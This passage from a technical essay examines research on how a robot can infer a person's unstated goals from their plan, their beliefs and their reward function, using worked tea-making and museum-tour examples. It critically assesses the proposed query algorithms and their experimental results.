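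The observer should also respond differently to the two kinds of bad plan. If Alice's plan is ill-formed, the observer can give her the right address. If it is incoherent, the observer should suspect that its own picture of her beliefs is wrong, and might ask her what she believes. In a related paper, *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith point out that people can be wrong about whether other agents' plans will work, not just their own. The tea drinker might reject the robot's plan because of such a mistake.

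Planning over beliefs about beliefs takes a lot of computation, and in its most general form no program can always determine whether a plan exists. On restricted versions of the problem with seven candidate goals, the runs that Shvo and colleagues completed took from a fraction of a second to about 16 minutes, and others exceeded the 30-minute limit. Their program also needs a list of candidate goals, and it works only if everyone agrees on each action's preconditions. It can therefore represent a person who is wrong about the facts or about an action's effects, but not one who is wrong about what an action requires.

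### Upper and lower bounds on the true goal

Mechergui and Sreedharan obtain the list of candidates from the plan itself. Let π_H be the human's plan. Simulating it in the human model gives the imagined final state:

S_H = T(π_H, I_H, D_H).

They make two assumptions about the true goal G*. The human really wants everything they asked for, so G_H ⊆ G*. And the plan would achieve everything they want if the human model were correct, so G* ⊆ S_H. Together these give

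G_H ⊆ G* ⊆ S_H.

The stated goal is a lower bound on the true goal, and the final state the human imagines, S_H, is an upper bound. A fact that is false in S_H cannot be part of the goal, since the human would then have proposed a plan they believed would fail. If S_H contains k facts that the human didn't ask for, there are 2ᵏ candidate goals.

Sometimes the robot needs no information beyond the upper bound. If it can reach a state that contains all of S_H, that state also contains G*, whichever candidate G* is. The robot can check this by solving one ordinary planning problem with S_H as the goal, whereas the Ramírez–Geffner method needs two problems for every candidate. If the robot cannot reach such a state and asks nothing, it has no guarantee of success, because S_H is itself one of the candidates.

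In 13 of Mechergui and Sreedharan's 25 test problems, the robot could reproduce the whole imagined state and so had nothing to ask. In one of these problems, the state contained 69 facts that nobody had requested. Robots may manage this less often in practice, because the robot in these tests had every action the human attributed to it, and the human was wrong only about some preconditions and delete effects. Even these errors can make the imagined state impossible to reproduce. For example, someone who forgets that lifting a block removes it from the table imagines a block that is in the robot's gripper and on the table at once.

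The human's plan can limit what the goal could be without helping the robot achieve it. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that their problem is at least as hard as classical planning by imagining a human who believes that the robot can achieve the goal with a single action that has no preconditions. The robot can simulate this one-step plan as easily as a careful one, but then has to solve the entire task itself. Sikes and Sreedharan also use test problems in which the human is too optimistic. They kept a problem only if the human's plan worked in the human model alone and the false beliefs had made the plan shorter.

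### The tea example with costs

A simplified version of the kitchen shows how the bounds work. It tracks four facts, all false at the start: the tea is made, the robot has used good leaves, the robot has climbed the ladder, and the ladder is at the cupboard. Every action has a cost of 1. In the human model, the user's plan changes these facts as follows.

| Step | Cost so far | Facts that become true |
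|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ladder | 1 | None |
| Place it at the cupboard | 2 | Ladder at cupboard |
| Climb it | 3 | Ladder climbed |
| Take the good leaves | 4 | None |
| Brew the tea | 5 | Tea made, good leaves used |

The imagined final state contains all four facts. The user asked for one of them, and each of the other three may or may not matter, so there are 2³ = 8 candidate goals. If we added six facts that stay false throughout the plan, such as "there is milk in the tea", there would be 512 candidates based on the request alone, but the plan would still reduce them to eight.

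Now suppose the robot cannot climb but has an arm that extends to the top shelf, which the user doesn't know about. The optimal plan for each candidate then has a different cost in the two models.

| Wanted in addition to tea | Cost in the human model | Cost in the robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Ladder at cupboard | 4 | 4 |
| Good leaves | 5 | 3 |
| Good leaves, ladder at cupboard | 5 | 5 |
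| Ladder climbed | 5 | Impossible |
| Ladder climbed, ladder at cupboard | 5 | Impossible |
| Good leaves, ladder climbed | 5 | Impossible |
| All three | 5 | Impossible |

The robot cannot reproduce the whole imagined state, but it can come close. If it fetches the ladder, places it at the cupboard, extends its arm, takes the good leaves and brews the tea, it satisfies all four candidate goals that don't involve climbing. No plan satisfies any of the other four. The robot therefore only needs to know whether the user wants it to climb the ladder. If they don't, this plan is certain to work, even though the robot still doesn't know whether they care about the leaves.

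If the person only wants good tea, that certainty means a plan of five steps instead of three, and a ladder in front of the cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't include this waste in their definition of success, because they count the robot's questions and not its actions.

The bounds don't depend on the costs in the human model. Those costs help the robot judge which candidates are likely, and so which fact to ask about first. But six of the eight candidates have a cost of five in the human model, so cost alone cannot distinguish between those six.

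### When the bounds fail

The upper bound excludes the true goal if the human's plan wouldn't achieve it even in the human model. Suppose the user wants sweet tea but forgets to include sugar in the plan. The plan then produces unsweetened tea in the human model, so "the tea is sweet" isn't in S_H, and a robot that reproduces S_H perfectly will serve tea the user doesn't want. Pollack's definition of a plan allows for such mistakes, because it requires only that the person believe the plan will work. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that executing the plan in the human model would achieve the true goal, which rules out errors of reasoning as well as omissions. The robot can check part of this assumption by testing whether the simulated plan runs to the end and achieves the stated goal, but it can't test whether the plan achieves the unstated part.

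The lower bound can also fail, because the stated goal may contain a fact that isn't part of the true goal. For example, a user might ask for "tea, using the ladder" only because they think the ladder is necessary. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm first checks whether the robot can achieve the stated goal. If the robot can't use the ladder, the algorithm would report that no plan exists, even though the user would have been happy for the robot to use its arm.

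The robot can also rule out the true goal by simulating the plan in the wrong human model. Suppose the user's fourth step is "take the tin from the top shelf", because they believe the good leaves are in it. Somebody swapped the tins yesterday, and the robot wrongly assumes that the user knows. In the robot's simulation, the plan ends with tea made from poor leaves, so the robot rules out tea made from good leaves, which is what the user wants.

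Shvo and colleagues measured how much such an error can matter. In their test, Eve needs help and sets off for where she believes Alice is, unaware that Alice has moved. Bob watches her and tries to infer her destination. One version of Bob knows about Eve's false belief, while the other thinks she knows where Alice really is. The researchers compared how often each version ranked the true destination first across 20 problems.

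| Share of Eve's actions observed | Bob is right about Eve's belief | Bob is wrong about Eve's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 100% | 15% |

The test is small, and Shvo and colleagues note that the damage depends on how relevant the observer's error is. Still, seeing three times as many actions helped the mistaken Bob in only one more problem out of 20. More observations help little if the observer interprets them using the wrong beliefs.

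The upper bound holds as long as the robot's simulation ends in a state that includes everything the human wants, even if the robot doesn't know everything the human believes. The robot may do unnecessary work or ask an unnecessary question if an error adds a fact to that state, and it may miss the goal entirely if an error removes one.

The human and the robot must also share a vocabulary. If the user wants tea in their grandmother's cup but the robot has no fluent for which cup is used, the true goal isn't among the candidates. The robot can then use any cup in the house and still match every fluent in the imagined state.

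Finally, anything the user wants to happen along the way must be recorded in the final state. In an early version of their paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the human cares only about the outcome. Someone who wants the robot to clean its gripper before touching the leaves doesn't fit this assumption, because a robot that cleans it afterwards reaches the same final state. The designer can solve this by adding a fluent such as "the gripper was clean when it took the leaves", if they think of it.

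Adding such fluents can weaken the guarantee. One example is "ladder climbed", which records how the robot got the leaves. Without it, the imagined final state in the tea example would contain only three facts, and the robot would not need to ask anything because it can achieve all three in five steps. Including the fluent protects the rare user who wants the robot to climb, but everyone else then has to answer a question.

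### More than one possible human model

A robot that isn't sure what the human believes can simulate the plan in every human model it considers possible. If there are m of them, this gives m imagined final states, S₁ to S_m. The true goal lies within one of these states, but the robot doesn't know which. It can therefore be sure only that

G* ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_m.

Using only the facts that all the imagined states share would be unsafe. In the swapped-tins example, the plan ends with good leaves if the user doesn't know about the swap and with poor leaves if they do. The shared facts are that the tea is made, the ladder is at the cupboard and the robot has climbed it. A robot that aimed only for those would have no reason to use good leaves.

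Adding another possible model can enlarge the union but never shrink it, so the less the robot knows about the human's beliefs, the looser the upper bound becomes. In the tins example, the union contains five facts, four of them unrequested. Each model gives eight candidate goals and four are common to both, so there are 12 in total. There would be 2⁴ = 16 if every combination of the unrequested facts were possible, but neither model allows the user to want both kinds of leaves. But to guarantee the user's goal without asking anything, the robot would have to achieve the whole union, which means making the tea with good leaves and poor leaves at the same time.

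The plan also provides some evidence about what the human believes, because the robot can discard any human model in which the plan can't be carried out or doesn't achieve the stated goal. This evidence isn't enough if the robot rules out no models in advance. For every fact in the vocabulary, the plan makes that fact true in some possible human model, so if the robot takes the union of these facts across models, it can't exclude any of them as an unstated goal. Tulli and colleagues use a union in the same way for tasks with uncertain outcomes. They collect the states that every route to the goal must pass through in each possible human model, and treat all of them as possible unstated subgoals.

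### Wishes that something not happen

The upper bound as it stands doesn't protect the user from side effects. Suppose the robot spills water while filling the kettle with its arm extended. The floor is dry in the imagined final state, but only because that state doesn't include the fact "the floor is wet". The robot only has to reach a state that contains S_H, and that state can include any other facts, such as a wet floor.

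Mechergui and Sreedharan address this by adding a fluent for the negation, "the floor is dry", and changing the actions so that the two fluents always have opposite values. The imagined final state then contains "the floor is dry", so a robot that reproduces the state has to keep the floor dry or clean up afterwards. This works even if the user doesn't foresee the spill or know that the robot has an arm, as long as their own plan would leave the floor dry.

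This protection makes the imagined state harder to reproduce. If the designer adds a negation for every fluent, S_H contains either the fluent or its negation in each case, so the only state that contains all of S_H is S_H itself. If there are ten fluents and four are true at the end of the human's plan, the robot has to match ten facts instead of four. The number of candidate goals also grows.

| Vocabulary | Candidates from the request alone | Candidates from the request and the plan |
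|---|---|---|
| Ten fluents | 512 | 8 |
| Ten fluents and their negations | 19,683 | 512 |

The larger figure on the left is 3⁹ because, for each of the nine unrequested facts, the user may want it to be true, want it to be false, or not care. The plan shows which value the user expects each fact to have, which reduces the three possibilities to two.

The robot's own solution may also count as a side effect. If the vocabulary includes "the robot has used its arm", full negation adds "the robot has not used its arm" to the imagined final state. The user has never considered this, since they don't know about the arm. But the robot can no longer be sure that its plan is acceptable, even if it knows that the user doesn't care about climbing. It can use the arm to get the good leaves or use the poor ones without it, but either choice violates some of the remaining candidates.

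A designer can avoid many of these conflicts by adding negations only for things people are likely to mind, such as wet floors and broken cups. This takes some foresight about which outcomes are bad, but not about how the robot might cause them. The negations also apply only to the final state, so a robot could flood the kitchen and then mop it without violating them. To prevent this, the designer needs either a fluent such as "the floor has stayed dry", which starts out true and becomes permanently false after a spill, or a list of states the robot must never enter.

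## Which questions should the robot ask?

To be certain of success in the kitchen, the robot only needs to know whether the user wants it to climb the ladder. The user knows the answer, so the robot can ask. A larger task may have dozens of such unknowns, most of them trivial, and the robot has to pick out the few that affect what it should do.

Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot ask about one fact at a time, because the question itself raises a possibility that the user hadn't considered. Tulli and colleagues have their robot ask about individual states for the same reason. A general question such as "is tea all you want?" helps only if the user has forgotten something. It won't reveal a wish that the user takes for granted, such as wanting the tea made with water.

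The wording of a question can affect the answer. If the robot asks "do you want me to climb the ladder?", a user who thinks there is no other way to reach the good leaves may say yes, meaning only that they want the leaves. "Would you mind if I got the leaves without climbing?" avoids this confusion. The formal version of the problem excludes this confusion by assuming that the human always answers correctly.

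### The goal alignment problem

Mechergui and Sreedharan call the formal problem human-aware goal alignment. The robot starts with its own model (D_R and I_R), the human model (D_H and I_H), the stated goal G_H and the human's plan π_H. It can also put queries to an oracle, which stands for the human and answers questions about single fluents:

O(f) = 1 if f ∈ G*, and O(f) = 0 otherwise.

The true goal G* is hidden, but it includes everything in the stated goal and nothing outside the imagined final state. The robot must find a plan π_R such that T(π_R, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G*, if one exists, while asking as few questions as possible.

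Other researchers have studied how an agent should choose which side effects to ask about. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), an agent may change a feature of its surroundings only with the user's explicit permission, and it chooses which features to ask about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, look for an algorithm that asks about as few side effects as possible before it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. The tea robot's questioning can end in the same two ways, but the robot can also use the human's plan to decide what to ask.

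Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that goal alignment is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for such problems. Bylander showed in 1994 that deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is both in PSPACE and PSPACE-hard.

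The proof turns any classical planning problem into a goal alignment problem. The robot receives the original actions and initial state, and the original goal becomes G*. The human's plan is the single precondition-free action described earlier, which achieves the whole goal only in the human model. The robot may ask as many questions as there are fluents. It can then satisfy the human if and only if the original planning problem has a solution, so any fast method for goal alignment would also solve planning problems quickly.

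The robot in this proof can ask about everything, so all the difficulty comes from planning. The proof therefore doesn't establish how hard it is to choose good questions. It also concerns the worst case, and ordinary planners solve many practical problems quickly.

### The algorithm

The algorithm that Mechergui and Sreedharan propose uses an ordinary planner at almost every step:

1. Check whether the robot can achieve the stated goal. If it can't, report that no plan exists.
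2. Look for a plan that achieves the whole imagined final state. If there is one, use it and ask nothing.
3. Otherwise, rank the unrequested facts in that state by the value of asking about each one.
4. Ask about the fact at the top of the list. If the human says yes, add it to the goal, and report that no plan exists if the robot can't achieve the enlarged goal. If the human says no, drop the fact and look for a plan that achieves the stated goal, every confirmed fact and every fact still on the list. If there is one, use it. Otherwise, ask about the next fact.
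5. If the list runs out, plan for the stated goal and the confirmed facts.

In the kitchen, the robot stops asking questions and makes the tea as soon as the user says that climbing doesn't matter. If the user wants it to climb, the robot reports that no plan exists. It doesn't offer to make good tea without climbing, though the user might have accepted that as second best.

The algorithm always finds a suitable plan if there is one, because in the worst case it asks about every unrequested fact. It may ask more questions than necessary, depending on the ranking in step 3.

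### How the robot ranks its questions

A question is useful to the extent that the answer would settle whether the robot can satisfy the true goal. For each fact f, Mechergui and Sreedharan calculate

V_Q(f) = p(f) × V(yes) + (1 − p(f)) × V(no),

where p(f) is the probability that f belongs to the true goal. V(yes) and V(no) measure how certain the robot would be after each answer. They equal 1 if it would know either that its goal is impossible or that a single plan will satisfy the human whatever the remaining answers are.

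Calculating these values exactly could mean testing every candidate goal, and the number of candidates doubles with each unrequested fact. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore use an approximation. B is the set of blocking facts, which stop the robot from reproducing the imagined state. If the robot cannot achieve f, V(yes) is 1, because a yes would prove the goal impossible. Otherwise, V(yes) is the product of the probabilities of all the facts in B. V(no) is the same product, excluding f if it is in B. An empty product is 1.

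A 2023 version of the work assumes that the robot can achieve any facts together if it can achieve each one separately, but acknowledges that this is often false. For example, a robot can hold a block or leave it on the table, but not both. The later version allows for such conflicts by defining B as the facts that the robot cannot achieve together.

The probabilities come from the cost of the human's plan. The user asked only for tea, which takes two steps in the human model, but suggested a plan with five. A fact that would explain the three extra steps is more likely to be something they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan give each fact the weight

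exp(−β × |C(π_H) − C(f)|),

where C(π_H) is the cost of the human's plan and C(f) is the cost of an optimal plan, in the human model, for the stated goal plus f. They adapted this from the Ramírez–Geffner method. The human's plan already achieves f in the human model, so C(f) can never be the larger of the two costs. The weight is 1 when f accounts for the full length of the plan, and it falls as more steps remain unexplained.

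With β = 1, "good leaves" and "ladder climbed" have a weight of 1, since each requires five steps in the human model. "Ladder at cupboard" requires only four, so its weight is exp(−1), or about 0.37.

In the formula, the probabilities are only proportional to these weights. Mechergui and Sreedharan don't explain how they convert the weights into probabilities, and the choice affects the order of the questions. Suppose the program uses the weights as probabilities. Climbing is the only blocking fact, and its probability is 1. For the good leaves and the ladder's position, V(yes) and V(no) are both 1, so each question has a value of 1. For climbing, V(yes) is 1 because the robot can't climb, and V(no) is 1 because no other blocking facts remain. All three questions therefore tie, so the calculation doesn't favor asking about climbing first.

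Proper probabilities break the tie. One way to get them is to weight each of the eight candidate goals by how well it explains the five-step plan. Six candidates get a weight of 1, the one that adds only the ladder's position gets 0.37, and tea alone gets 0.05, for a total of 6.42. Four of the candidates with a weight of 1 include climbing, so the probability that the user wants the robot to climb is 4/6.42, or about 0.62.

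| Unrequested fact | Weight | Value if weights serve as probabilities | Value with proper probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder climbed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Good leaves | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Ladder at cupboard | 0.37 | 1 | 0.62 |

The robot would now ask about climbing first and need only one question. Any probability below 1 for climbing would have this effect. This agrees with Tulli and colleagues' proof, for a related problem, that a robot should first ask about the candidates it can't achieve.

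The two lower values are equal because V(yes) and V(no) are the same product when a fact isn't blocking, so the fact's own probability cancels out. The cost weights therefore affect the order only through the blocking facts, however strongly the weights suggest that the user wants good leaves.

A tie may explain an odd result in the original paper. Mechergui and Sreedharan write that their algorithm finds a plan for the tea problem once it has asked about the ladder, but it asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, and as many as eight. If there were eight candidate facts and the program asked about them in random order, it would take an average of 4.5 questions to reach the ladder. The reported average doesn't prove that the order was random, but it fits a random order much better than a ranking that always puts the ladder first.

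### Telling ends from means

Mechergui and Sreedharan hope to use the human model to distinguish facts the person intended from side effects. In the kitchen example, cost only partly separates the two. It gives the ladder's position a lower weight because a user who wanted only that could have stopped before climbing. But it gives the climb the same weight as the good leaves, although the climb is almost certainly a means and the leaves an end.

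The weight can fail to distinguish a goal from a means of reaching it, because it measures how much of the plan a fact requires, and the means can require as much as the goal. In the human model, the robot can't take the good leaves without climbing, and the shortest plan that includes climbing is as long as the user's own plan. Changing β doesn't help, because neither fact leaves any steps unexplained, so both have a weight of 1 at any β.

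Updating its probabilities after each answer could help the robot choose its next question. Suppose it asks about the leaves first and the user says yes. The four remaining candidate goals all take five steps, so the probability that the user also wants the robot to climb falls from 0.62 to 0.5, the value it would have without any evidence from the number of steps. The wish for good leaves already explains the climb. The published algorithm doesn't make this update because it ranks the facts only once, before the first question.

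To go below 0.5, the robot needs other evidence. It could use general knowledge about people, who rarely want a ladder climbed for its own sake. It could also check how the plan's steps depend on each other. The robot must be on the ladder to take the good leaves, but no later step requires the finished tea to contain good leaves. A fact that later steps depend on is more likely to be only a means, although someone might turn on the oven both to bake a cake and to warm the kitchen.

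The structure of a plan can also suggest a goal that the human didn't state. In Sikes and Sreedharan's example from a planetary rover test domain, a human's plan included calibrating a camera for a particular target. A language model generated a question about whether the human also wanted the rover to take and send an image of that target. This is a better question than whether the human wants a calibrated camera, because the image is the probable purpose of the calibration.

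### When the human leaves out several things

The weights are also misleading when a person has several unstated wishes, because the formula scores each fact separately. Suppose a user asks for tea but also wants milk and sugar, each of which adds two steps, and their plan has six steps. Tea with milk takes only four, so milk leaves two steps unexplained and gets a weight of exp(−2), or about 0.14. Sugar gets the same weight. Milk and sugar together would explain all six steps, but the formula doesn't score combinations.

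Comparing all four combinations gives a very different answer. If they are equally likely at the start, the probability that the user wants milk is about 0.88, and the same goes for sugar. With four such extras instead of two, the plan has ten steps and the formula's weight for each extra falls to about 0.0025, while comparing all combinations still gives 0.88. The formula therefore gives each unstated goal less weight as the number of unstated goals grows.

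A low weight can put the milk question behind questions about other blocking facts that the user doesn't care about. This delay matters if the robot can't get milk at all, because a yes to the milk question would immediately show that the robot can't satisfy the user.

With 20 facts, there are more than a million combinations, so considering them all is impractical. Recalculating the weights after each yes takes less computation. Once the user confirms that they want milk, the plan for tea with milk and sugar takes six steps, and the weight for sugar rises from 0.14 to 1. However, the robot would have to solve another planning problem for each remaining fact after every yes, and it might still ask many questions before getting the first yes.

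### How many questions the algorithm asked

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 problems, five from each of five domains used in international planning competitions. They used each problem's original goal as the true goal and deleted one randomly chosen predicate, a single required fact, to create the stated goal. The robot used the original domain model. They created the human model by randomly deleting preconditions and delete effects from the original, which made the human too optimistic. They set β to 1 and ran each problem ten times.

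A program answered the questions in place of human participants. It checked whether each fact was in the true goal, so its answers had none of the errors a person might make by misunderstanding a question or confusing a means with an end. The researchers compared the average number of questions with the number of unrequested facts in the imagined state, which is how many questions a robot would need if it asked about every one.

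| Domain | Problems that needed no questions | Average questions in the other problems, out of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 0 of 5 | 2.6 of 3; 3.8 of 4; 5.9 of 7; 6.4 of 7; 7.3 of 8 |
| Driverlog (drivers and trucks) | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 6.7 of 24; 14 of 25 |
| Logistics (moving packages) | 2 of 5 | 9.8 of 12; 10.3 of 12; 10.8 of 12 |
| Rover (planetary exploration) | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

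The 13 problems that needed no questions are the clearest success in the experiment, but this success is due to the upper bound, since the algorithm doesn't use the ranking in these cases.

In the other 12 problems, the robot asked on average about three quarters of the questions it could have asked. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that the reduction was small in Blocksworld and attribute this to the small number of facts in its final states. The robot also asked close to the maximum number of questions in the three Logistics problems that required any. In the hardest Rover problem, it asked an average of 29.3 questions, well below 55 but still far more than most people would tolerate.

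It is unclear how much the ranking contributed even in these 12 problems. Any order of questions would save some effort, because the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a safe plan. If one unwanted fact out of 55 were blocking the plan, a random order would find it after 28 questions on average. With one blocking fact out of 25, the average would be 13, close to the 14 reported for one of the Elevators problems. The paper doesn't give the number of blocking facts in each problem, so these figures are only suggestive. Comparing the ranking with a random order, under the same stopping rule, would have shown whether it helps.

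The number of blocking facts might also explain the Blocksworld results. If the human must reject four particular facts out of seven before the robot can find a plan, asking about the facts in random order takes 6.4 questions on average. False beliefs about blocks easily produce blocking facts like these.

The way the researchers created the problems also left parts of the method untested. They deleted only one goal predicate, so the missing fact always accounted for the full cost of an optimal human plan and received the maximum weight. This meant the difficulty with several unstated wishes could not arise. The robot could also always achieve the true goal, because the goal came from a solvable competition problem and the robot used the original model, so the experiment never tested how quickly the algorithm discovers that the robot can't give the human what they want.

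The computation was fast. Problems without questions took between 0.7 and 4.7 seconds on average, and the hardest Rover problem took about 35 seconds. Mechergui and Sreedharan consider this acceptable for real-time use, although a real person would also need time to read and answer 29 questions.

### Fewer questions or less work

The algorithm often avoids questions by doing extra work, such as leaving an unused ladder at the cupboard in case the user wants it there.

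One more question would usually avoid this. If there is a 10% chance that the user cares where the ladder is, asking saves the robot two steps nine times out of ten, or 1.8 steps on average. The question is worth asking if it would bother the user less than those extra steps. The goal alignment problem can't represent this choice because its objective includes only the number of questions.

The 13 problems solved without questions may involve much more unnecessary work. In the Rover problem with 69 unrequested facts, the robot achieved all of them when the human wanted only one. Some may have been true from the start and required no effort, but the paper reports only the number of questions and the running time, so the amount of wasted work is unknown. Tulli and colleagues also prioritize fewer questions over shorter routes. They propose a user study of whether people would accept more questions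 if this made the agent significantly more efficient.

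## What goes unsaid because it seems inevitable or impossible?

Most people who ask for something don't explain how to do it. Without a plan, the robot doesn't know what final state the person imagines, so it can't use that state to narrow down what they might want. It can still learn something from the request if it knows how the person pictures the task, because people have little reason to ask for what they think will happen anyway, or to forbid what they think can't happen. The tourist in the museum example assumes that every route crosses the river and passes through the centre, and so has little reason to ask for either.

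### Places on every route

Tulli and colleagues call such a place a bottleneck state, meaning a state that the agent must pass through on every possible way from the start to the goal. They assume that a person's unstated wishes, which they call implicit subgoals, are all bottlenecks in the human model. If B_H is the set of those bottlenecks and I_G the set of implicit subgoals, then

I_G ⊆ B_H.

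This is an upper bound on what the person may want, as the imagined final state was for the tea drinker.

The bound leaves out anything the person thinks is likely but avoidable. Suppose the tourist believes that two streets lead from the bridge to the centre, one through a market and the other past a row of offices. Neither street is a bottleneck, so the robot never considers that the tourist may want to see the market. The reasoning is that someone who knows there is a choice and cares about it will mention it. That is plausible for a careful person, but a tourist might say nothing because they expect any sensible guide to choose the market.

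As before, a robot that is unsure of the human's model takes the union of the candidate goals under every possible model. If the tourist might think the only way across the river is a bridge, or might think it is a ferry, the candidates are the bridge, the ferry landing and the centre.

People can disagree about probabilities, so there may be infinitely many possible models. Tulli and colleagues remove the probabilities by determinization, which splits an action with several possible outcomes into several actions with one certain outcome each. If a bus reaches the centre 90% of the time and breaks down 10% of the time, the new model has one action that always reaches the centre and another that always ends in a breakdown. Every route that could reach the goal still can, and no new routes appear, so the bottlenecks stay the same. Two people who disagree only about how often the bus breaks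 down now have the same model.

With a finite number of states and actions, the number of possible determinized models is also finite. For each pair of states, a person may or may not believe that the robot can get from one to the other in a single step, so a 4×4 grid allows up to 2²⁵⁶ models. The reported experiments used 5 to 20 models.

To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the robot plans with a large penalty for entering that state and a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, the robot can reach the goal without entering the state, so it is not a bottleneck. In a determinized model, this is the same as removing the state and checking whether the goal is still reachable.

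### What the robot can achieve together

The robot then determines which candidates it can achieve in its own model. It adds to each state a record of the subgoals it has already visited, because arriving at the museum after crossing the bridge is different from arriving by metro. Each subgoal doubles the number of states, so a grid of 16 cells with five subgoals becomes a problem with 512 states. The robot searches this expanded model for the maximal achievable subsets, which are groups of candidates that one policy can achieve together, but where adding any other candidate would make the group unachievable.

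If one group contains every candidate, the robot doesn't need to ask anything. In the museum example, the guide can plan a walk over the bridge and through the centre. It never mentions the metro, even if the tourist would have preferred a short ride to a long walk. It has to ask only if something prevents the walk, such as a closed bridge.

Tulli and colleagues treat the choice of questions as another Markov decision process, in which the state records what the person has confirmed and rejected so far. Questioning ends in success when a single achievable group contains all the confirmed and undecided candidates, and in failure when no group contains all the confirmed ones.

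The paper proves that the robot should begin by asking about the bottlenecks it can't reach. If the bridge is closed, the guide can't promise success until it knows that the tourist doesn't need to cross it, and if the tourist does need to, the questioning can end there. A guide that starts with another question will usually have to ask about the bridge later anyway. The rule also saves computation, because the robot only has to plan its questions about the reachable candidates. As printed, the rule applies when the number of undecided unreachable bottlenecks is below zero, which is impossible, so the condition should be above zero.

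The proof assumes that yes and no are equally likely. Suppose the tourist also expects every walk to pass a cathedral and a market, but the guide has time for only one. The following averages assume the guide chooses its later questions as well as possible.

| Chance that the tourist cares about each place | Average questions, bridge first | Average questions, cathedral first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for all three | 1.75 | 2.25 |
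| 1% for the bridge, 99% for the others | 2.97 | 2.01 |

In the second case, the tourist will probably say yes to both the cathedral and the market, which would prove that the guide can't satisfy them, so asking about the bridge first wastes a question. Tulli and colleagues' general definition of an optimal question allows unequal probabilities, so a robot that knows something about what people like shouldn't follow the rule automatically.

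### Tests on grids

Tulli and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid world: a maze, four rooms with doorways between them, a grid with puddles, and one with valuable and dangerous rocks. They compared it with a program that asks about every candidate.

| Grid | Average questions with the method | Average questions when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 3.7 to 4.8 |
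| 6×6 | 3.2 to 4.3 | 3.7 to 7.7 |
| 8×8, except Four Rooms | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| 8×8, Four Rooms | about 3.2 | 3.2 |

The saving is about 72% on most of the 8×8 grids, which suggests that the method becomes more useful as the number of candidates grows. But each setting had only three trials, and the number of questions varied a lot between them. In Four Rooms, the difference was statistically significant on the 4×4 grid but not on the 6×6 grid. Asking about everything is also an easy baseline to beat. As with the tea robot's questions, a random order with the same stopping rule would have been a better test of the ranking.

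The method was slow on the larger grids, where eliminating unachievable combinations took more than five minutes. Finding the bottlenecks in the maze took less than two seconds when 10% of cells had obstacles, but 27 seconds when the researchers raised the share to 15%. The number of bottlenecks also rose, which makes sense because a person who believes there are more walls sees fewer ways through and so takes more for granted.

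These tests used random arrangements of obstacles as human models and involved no people, so they provide no evidence that real people's unstated wishes only involve places they think are unavoidable.

### The expectations behind a reward function

Bottlenecks can't reveal a wish to avoid something. For example, a tourist who is afraid of tunnels doesn't mention it because they don't know there is a metro. Mechergui and Sreedharan's work on expectation alignment covers both kinds of omission. In it, the human gives the robot a reward function, and the robot tries to infer the expectations that led the human to write it.

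The expectation set is a list of requirements of the form ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each requirement limits how often the robot visits the states in S_e. The measure is the discounted occupancy frequency, which adds up the probability of being in a state at each time step and gives later steps less weight:

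x(s) = Σₜ γᵗ P(the robot is in state s at time t).

The requirement ⟨{metro}, =, 0⟩ forbids the metro, and ⟨{museum}, >, 0⟩ requires the frequency of museum visits to be above zero. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm uses only these two forms. The second is weak, because a policy that got the tourist to the museum once in a million trips would satisfy it.

People could in principle list their expectations instead of writing a reward function. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that the list might be very long, while a reward function can be a short piece of code. The list would also omit anything people believe can't happen.

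A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the human thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the human model. The human then has no reason to look for a better function, even if an optimal policy in the robot's model breaks one of those expectations, which makes the function misspecified.

### Two switches and no correct reward

The example of the confused supervisor shows that a human-sufficient reward function may be impossible to get right. Suppose the supervisor believes that switch A leads to the safe state and switch B to the unsafe one, when the opposite is true. The robot acts only once, so only the reward for pressing each switch matters. To be human-sufficient, the function must reward A more than B, so the robot presses A and ends up in the unsafe state. A function that favours B would lead the robot to the safe state, but the supervisor would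 reject it because they believe B is the unsafe choice. No reward function is therefore right in both the supervisor's model and the true one. The supervisor's expectations, to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, apply equally well in both.

This proof works only if rewards depend on actions. If the supervisor could give a reward of 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for being in the unsafe one, the same reward function would work in both models. Mechergui and Sreedharan define rewards for state-action pairs in their theory, but in their experiments they attach rewards to states alone, so the proof doesn't apply there.

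A different example does support the theorem. Someone wants a guard robot to check the kitchen and then stay in the hall, and believes that the only way to the hall is through the kitchen. In the human model, it is enough to reward each step in the hall more than a step anywhere else. But the robot can actually go straight to the hall, so with this reward it skips the kitchen. If the kitchen has the higher reward, the robot stays there. If the two rooms have the same reward, going straight to the hall and staying in the kitchen are both as good as doing what the person wants, so some optimal policies are still wrong. No reward that depends only on the room will work. The designer would have to add a record of whether the robot has checked the kitchen, much like the record of visited subgoals in Tulli and colleagues' expanded model.

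### Reading a reward in the world it was written for

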